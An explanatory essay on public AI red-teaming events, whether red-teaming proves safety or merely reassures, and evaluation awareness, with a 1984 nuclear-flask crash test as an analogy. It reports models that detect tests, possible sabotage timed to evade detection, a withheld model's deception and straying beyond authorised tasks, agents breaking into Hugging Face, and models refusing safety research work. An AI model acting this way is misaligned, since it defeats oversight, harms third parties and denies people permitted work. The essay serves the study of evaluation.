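| AI Democracy Projects, January 2024 | Election officials, journalists, academics and civil society groups | Answers from five leading models to questions about elections | A published account of the tests |
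| Greenwood, Tulsa, February 2024 | Local participants, in an event for the Black community | How a language model performed in everyday and business tasks | Mainly education about what the models could and couldn't do |

Adversarial Nibbler focused on ordinary users, who may receive a harmful picture without asking for one. For example, a prompt about people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people, and prompts containing the words "full body", "beach" and "ocean" produced nudity. A filter that checks only for offensive words in the prompt would miss these prompts.

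At DEF CON, volunteers competed for points over two and a half days. Some tried to get models to reveal credit card numbers, and others looked for biased statements about particular communities. Two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, organised the event with AI Village, a group within the convention. The White House's science office and the National Science Foundation also took part. The organisers designed the challenges so that people who couldn't program, including children, could play.

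The AI Democracy Projects were much smaller and relied on invited specialists. Participants rated the five models' answers to the same question, shown side by side, for accuracy, completeness, bias and harmfulness. A state or local election official can tell whether an answer about voting is wrong, which most DEF CON volunteers could not have done.

SeedAI and a local organisation, Black Tech Street, ran the event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. They called it "purple-teaming" because attackers and defenders worked together. One task was to have a model plan a business launch, including finances and marketing. A participant asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia whose land now lies under a reservoir, and the model could not answer. Another participant compared the event to giving "caviar to a baby" because they thought it overwhelmed beginners.

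### What participants could change

Singh and colleagues describe most red-teaming exercises as four steps. Organisers gather people who can think critically, give them access to a system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyse the results so that developers can reduce the faults and test later models. The public usually takes part only in the second and third steps, when the company has already built the model and nobody is asking whether it should have built something else.

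Participants had some chance of changing the product, but only if developers chose to act. A developer can use a successful attack to adjust a safety filter or as a training example. But even paid experts rarely heard what happened to their findings. One, a specialist in auditing algorithms, learned that the company might use his team's prompts to update its filters, but couldn't tell whether it had changed the filters or its content policy. The DEF CON organisers avoided depending entirely on companies by publishing their data, but the clearest result was another competition to find faults rather than a documented repair.

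Outsiders' influence over the test varied more. At DEF CON, the organisers chose the 21 kinds of fault in advance. This helped beginners and made scoring possible, but a practitioner told Singh and colleagues that testers with a list tend to fall back on it even when encouraged to look further. Adversarial Nibbler used only four broad categories, which left more room for testers to find unexpected faults. The AI Democracy Projects gave outsiders the most control, because journalists and academics ran the tests instead of the companies. But most participants were officials and specialists, so the event shifted power away from developers but gave little of it to ordinary voters.

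None of the events gave participants a formal role in writing the rules. Before DEF CON, seven leading AI companies had already reached an agreement with the White House that included red-teaming, so the event did more to popularise that policy than to shape it. In *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, written within days of the event, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) praised it for letting people take part in a practice central to government policy. They also argued that red-teaming could support accountability only alongside laws and enforcement, and that the public should help decide whether a technology is needed at all. Blili-Hamelin belonged to one of the event's partner organisations, so this criticism came partly from an insider. AIDS activists had gone further by winning the right to vote on the committees that oversaw drug trials.

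### Improving a system or overseeing its maker

Members of the same research team later distinguished two uses of public feedback. Instrumental feedback helps a developer improve a system. A person's objection to a racist picture, for instance, becomes a labelled example that engineers can count, compare with others and use in training. Deliberative feedback helps the public oversee the developer. In this case, people respond to the same picture by arguing about whose work trained the model, who profits from it and who should answer for the harm. Adversarial Nibbler mostly collected instrumental feedback, the Tulsa event mostly encouraged deliberative feedback, and DEF CON did some of both.

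The distinction draws on a dispute between two American writers in the 1920s. The journalist Walter Lippmann thought citizens could not know enough about every public question, and wanted experts to do more of the governing. The philosopher John Dewey answered that experts would serve the interests of a few unless the people affected could tell them what they needed. Dewey thought a public forms when people discover a shared problem.

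The researchers call the groups at these events "experimental publics", temporary groups that form around an organised attempt to judge a technology. They form when the technology's effects are uncertain, the stakes are high, and people can't easily separate questions of fact from questions of value. Pinch and Bijker's method starts with groups that already share a view of a technology, whereas people at a red-teaming event may work out their view while using it. One student at DEF CON, for instance, argued that models make more mistakes about Black people because the models have less data about them.

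This idea is a good argument for treating education as part of oversight, since people can hardly challenge a product they don't understand. Its weakness is that a temporary public disbands. A group that meets for a weekend can identify a fault, but someone has to check months later whether the company fixed it. The group's discussion counts as oversight only if the company has to respond to it.

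### An opportunity or free labour?

Developers have practical reasons both to involve the public and to limit its role. People use general-purpose models in more ways than a small team could foresee. Singh and colleagues report Anthropic's view that exercises with ordinary users come closest to how people use a model after release. But a company that published every fault at once might help attackers, and if it had to publish embarrassing results, it might choose easier tests or run fewer. An expert in AI risk who helped organise a public event thought most people "just want to be protected" and don't want to help design a model.

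Organisers emphasise what participants gain. The student who had asked about her home town said many of her fellow students planned to start AI projects at their colleges after DEF CON. A security specialist thought the event taught people to be wary, because anyone who has got a chatbot to produce whatever they like will be slower to trust it. These are benefits even if no model changes, but the evidence for them is a few people's impressions rather than a follow-up study.

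Another student, Zuri, valued the chance to make AI development fairer but worried that companies looked generous while they were "just harvesting data". Gillespie and colleagues add that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative. The companies get attacks they would otherwise have to pay someone to write, and whether anything useful comes of them depends on the companies' goodwill.

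Paying red-teamers would address only part of this criticism. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers but gave them no say in what it did with their results, while unpaid volunteers at an event run by journalists might help decide what the public learns. One AI governance researcher suggested paying red-teamers from public or charitable funds, which would make them less dependent on developers. The red-teamers would still need access to the model and a right to know what happened to their findings.

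People can also test a released model without an invitation, but Singh and colleagues warned in 2025 that American law did not protect researchers who did so in good faith. A company could suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use.

Singh and colleagues want developers and regulators to give more weight to harm in everyday use. They propose asking whether a person was using a system as its maker intended, and whether the public would consider that person's expectation of safety reasonable. Their example is an Air Canada customer who relied on the airline chatbot's wrong answer about refunds for bereavement travel. The customer was not on a red team but took the airline to a tribunal and won.

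## Can red-teaming show that an AI model is safe, or does it mainly reassure?

The customer who took Air Canada to a tribunal had relied on its chatbot without knowing how anyone had tested it. When a company announces that red-teamers attacked its model before release, customers know a little more, but not what kind of exercise it was. The sociologist Harry Collins, who described the experimenter's regress, distinguishes experiments, which people run when the outcome is in doubt, from displays, which they stage to convince others of an outcome they are already confident of.

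### A train crash on live television

One of Collins's cases is a train crash staged in Britain on 17 July 1984. The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), which ran the power stations of England and Wales, moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in 48-tonne steel containers called flasks. Under international rules, a flask had to withstand a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface, a shorter drop onto a steel bar, half an hour in a fire at 800°C and eight hours under water. Engineers could use scale models and calculations to show that it would. According to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*, critics asked whether a real flask would behave like a model, and the CEGB agreed to full-size tests, which it had resisted because of their cost. It dropped a flask in public in March 1984, and in the July crash it drove a 140-tonne locomotive and three carriages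 into a flask at about 100 mph.

The CEGB's guest brochure, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), describes the event as "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise" but a public demonstration of the board's confidence. Engineers had already calculated the forces and crashed a test vehicle into model flasks, none of which leaked. Guests had viewing stands, box lunches and a running commentary. Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, count more than 300 invited reporters and photographers and seven television crews. A booklet about the crash was titled "The CEGB Proves its Point", according to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*.

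The flask survived. Its internal pressure fell from 0.69 to 0.688 megapascals, which the gauge could barely detect and which would correspond to a leak of about half a litre of water. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the CEGB's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, as saying that anyone who still had doubts was "not going to be convinced by anything".

The crash was a milder test than the drop in March. Instruments recorded a peak acceleration of 49 times that of gravity. The flask and its wagon together weighed 61 tonnes, so the force was about 29 million newtons (61,000 × 49 × 9.81), compared with 75 million in the drop. A flask that falls nine metres lands at only about 30 mph, but it hits a surface that does not give way, whereas the front of a locomotive crumples.

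This comparison was useful to engineers because it suggested that the standard drop test was harsher than a very severe rail crash. It also let them check their calculations, which had predicted that the peak force in the crash would be about half that in the drop test. The measured figure was about 40 per cent. The CEGB staged the crash as a public display, but for the engineers it was partly an experiment.

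A Greenpeace spokesman said the tests were fixed, according to the catalogue entry for a radio interview, LBC/IRN's *Nuclear cargo train crash tests fixed* (1984). The CEGB's own data sheet lists ways the test differed from ordinary service. Engineers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and loaded the flask with steel bars instead of fuel. The flask was new, and its forged design was replacing an older one. The test also did not cover how the flask would withstand a fire after an impact.

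A flask could also hit something harder than a locomotive, such as rock below a bridge. The CEGB's engineers visited 77 bridges that flask trains crossed and found that 55 were more than nine metres high. But they estimated that a flask would fall more than 20 metres onto rock only about once in 100 million years, compared with once in 75,000 years for a collision like the one they had staged.

None of this shows that the CEGB rigged the crash, and some of the differences probably didn't matter. The engineers had calculated, for example, that the wagon had little effect on the peak force. But viewers could not tell by watching which differences mattered. Collins and Pinch observe in *The Golem at Large* that the people closest to a case are often the least sure about it, much as MacKenzie did about missiles. Television gave millions of people the impression of direct experience without the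 details that make specialists hesitate.

### The charge of "security theater"

An AI company that mentions red-teaming in a launch announcement may likewise be reporting an experiment, staging a display or doing both. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) looked at what the public could learn about six red-teaming exercises.

| What they tested | Who attacked it | Harmful answers made public by the time of the review |
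|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | A dataset of 38,961 attacks |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Another language model | Some examples |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Invited experts | Some examples |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | Specialists, including in national security | None, because the company judged them too sensitive |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Specialists | None |
| Several companies' models at DEF CON | Volunteers | None |

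All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led a company to withhold its model. A company can fix a fault before releasing a model, so the releases alone don't prove that the exercises were just for show. But the reports often left out what the company had fixed and whether the fix worked. None gave the full cost of the exercise, which would have helped outsiders plan their own. Feffer and colleagues also wanted companies to name the important risks they knew they had not tested.

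The choice of testers affected which risks they examined. Crowdworkers, who spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, tended to stick to subjects that quickly produced a harmful answer. Two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months. A reader who knows only that a company red-teamed its model can't tell whether it ran a long investigation or a series of short tasks.

Developers' public responses to outside research were also weak. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers on attacking AI systems and found that most of the weaknesses researchers had reported to companies persisted. They describe one exception, in which researchers made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. The researchers told OpenAI about the attack and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and banned it in its terms of use only after the paper was published.

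From this evidence, they argue that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verge[s] on security theater". But they also think that in every case red-teaming found faults that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They drew the six cases from public reports and news stories, and they acknowledge that companies might do effective work in private. Secret testing can improve a product, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust it.

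### Tests that changed a decision

The strongest evidence that safety testing does more than reassure is a case in which it stopped a release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks.

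A company that wanted only to reassure people would be unlikely to arrange for its own model to fail. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which is better evidence of serious testing than announcements that a model passed. It also means the pattern in the six earlier cases, where no exercise stopped a release, no longer holds for the whole industry.

But the decision does not show how good the tests were. They were part of OpenAI's wider alignment testing, and it is unclear from the reports whether red-teamers in particular found the faults. OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and a year earlier it might have released the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, cheated less than any other model on Gray Swan's tracker. This is consistent with OpenAI having fixed the faults, but the tracker has no GPT-6.1 score for comparison.

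Tests have also changed products in less dramatic ways. In 2025, for example, developers added safeguards to keep models from helping with biological weapons. Such changes show that testing can lead to repairs, but not how many faults remain.

### What 10,000 clean attempts can show

If testers make n attempts and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident, as with aircraft parts, that the failure rate is below about 3/n, provided that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. The CEGB's guests read that flasks had made more than 7,000 journeys without an accident that released radioactivity. By the same rule, that record alone could show only that the risk was below about one release in 2,300 journeys, or one every five years at 500 journeys a year. The CEGB's claim that a serious accident might happen once in ten million years therefore rested almost entirely on its tests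 and calculations.

If red-teamers attack an AI model 10,000 times without success, they can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That may be good enough for a tool that a few people use occasionally, but at that rate, ten million conversations would produce 3,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one in ten million, testers would need to make 30 million attacks without success.

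Red-teaming can easily miss a rare fault that later shows up in use. If a model fails once in a million conversations, 10,000 attempts have about a 99 per cent chance of finding no failures (e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99). Ten million conversations with users would produce about ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are, since ten rude answers matter much less than ten working recipes for a poison.

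The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/10,000. And 10,000 versions of the same request amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent attempts, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others.

Red-team attacks are also not a random sample of what users do. Attackers look for weak points, so their success rate usually exaggerates how often a model fails in ordinary conversation. But they may never try the innocent questions that most people ask. Suppose that 100,000 of ten million conversations are attacks and the rest are ordinary. If the red team made 10,000 attempts without causing a failure, and those attempts fairly represent the attacks, the attacks should cause at most about 30 failures. If the model also fails in one ordinary conversation in 100,000, that adds 99 failures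 of a kind the red team did not test for.

Real attackers can also learn from each other. A red team might find that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, but once someone posts that prompt online, thousands of people can copy it. The failure rate then depends on how fast the prompt spreads and how soon the company blocks it, and no test before release can measure either.

### Models that recognise a test

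An AI model with evaluation awareness can detect from a prompt that it is being tested, so it may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, unlike a jet engine, which behaves the same way on and off a test stand. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model may recognise a safety test without anyone having designed it to.

If a model recognises a test but behaves as it would have anyway, the result is still valid, but testers often can't tell whether it did. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Then only 1,000 of its 10,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to 3/1,000. If it recognises every test, more attempts of the same kind add no evidence.

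*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether a model working as a research assistant at an AI company would sabotage safety research. The institute tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In some scenarios, the model had to help make another model less inclined to preserve itself, and in others, the research would change the assistant itself.

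Another AI model ran the scenarios, playing the user and inventing the computer's replies. The institute copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to make the simulation more realistic. It then compared the simulation with records of its own staff using Claude Code. It also summarised the tasks in those records and ran them again in the simulation, which let the researchers separate clues in the simulated surroundings from clues in the task.

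On ordinary programming tasks, the Claude models could barely tell the simulation from real use. When they had to choose which of two records came from a test, the best model, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. Most of the others scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers did not include GPT-5 in this comparison.

The models easily distinguished the sabotage scenarios from real use, often pointing out that the stakes were unusually high. Some also said, without being asked, that they might be in a test. The early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 per cent of cases, or 17.1 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. Models that mentioned a test often still did the task as if it were real.

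The institute found no sabotage. An AI judge flagged some cases, but people checked a selection of them and found only false alarms. The early Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, for example on the grounds that a model should keep its ability to report wrongdoing. An open refusal is easier for a company to deal with than sabotage, because the researchers know the work has not been done.

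These results are some evidence that the models would not sabotage research, but Souly and colleagues point out that a model might do so only when it was confident of not getting caught. More realistic simulations cannot fully solve this, because the scenarios that matter most are unusual and so look like tests. The researchers' partial answer is that if companies give models equally sensitive real work, the models may suspect a test there too and behave the same way. That is plausible, but it fails if a model finds some other clue that the work is real. The records of real use also came from only one organisation.

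The four models date from 2025, and Souly and colleagues expected more capable models to recognise such scenarios more easily. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, describes a wider gap between tests before release and real use. It warns that models increasingly tell the two apart and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

Evaluation awareness undermines a good result more than a bad one. When GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in the institute's later simulations, it showed that it could do so and, in at least some circumstances, would. But if the model suspected that nothing was real, it might have treated the attack as part of a game.

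### What would make a clean result worth more

A company's own red team may hesitate to recommend blocking a release, while outside testers may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. The best evidence that independence helps comes from the factory auditors in Gujarat, who reported pollution more honestly when the factories neither chose nor paid them. In AI, Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of people at leading laboratories in which 98 per cent agreed that companies should commission outside red teams before releasing powerful models, but the survey did not test whether this works.

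Independent testers also need access to a model's reasoning. The AI Security Institute could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's. The institute recorded no case of GPT-5 mentioning that it might be in a test. GPT-5 may not have detected the tests, or it may have mentioned them only in reasoning that the institute could not read.

Feffer and colleagues drew up questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise, including who is on the team, what instructions and time it has, which version of the model it attacks and whether others could repeat the work. There is a strong case for publishing the answers, because changing the instructions or the scoring rule can change the result. The AI Security Institute's report discloses one such change, which allows readers to take it into account. Its simulator was originally instructed to find misbehaviour.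 When the researchers removed that instruction from some scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often and the early version of Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

Published crash ratings led carmakers to build safer cars, but nobody has yet shown that publishing red-team methods leads developers to build safer AI models. Published methods can also help attackers.

**Testing whole systems.** A model usually reaches people as part of a product that includes filters, tools and other software. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine every stage of such a system, from the decision to use AI to the system's retirement. Early on, a team might ask whether the problem needs AI, and later whether users will come to rely on the system too much. OpenAI and Mozilla, in comments to the US standards agency NIST, also recommended testing both models and whole systems.

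There is good evidence that tests of a single part can miss serious faults, as the evaluation of the banks' security card did. Testing one agent alone could not have revealed how OpenAI's agents would work together to attack Hugging Face. But a whole system has many more combinations to test, and companies change it often, so its test results go out of date sooner.

Incident reports describe failures that have already happened to users, so nobody has to predict them from a test. They can also reveal faults too rare for a red team to find, if enough users report them. The best evidence for incident reporting comes from aviation. AI companies have less experience with it, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may discourage them from disclosing incidents. Reports also miss failures that victims don't notice, such as a slightly biased answer or quiet sabotage.

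Feffer and colleagues want organisers to set an acceptable level of risk before they start, and to say who must fix the problems they find. Majumdar and colleagues add that someone should track each fault, decide how urgent it is and check that the repair has not caused a new one. They argue that red-teaming without these steps is "performative".

The evidence that consequences matter is fairly strong outside AI, as Volkswagen's confession shows. The clearest AI example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not release after it missed a standard. But OpenAI set that standard itself and could have relaxed it, as NASA did with its launch restriction. The current American testing order cannot block a release, and the EU's AI Act does not set a score that models must reach.
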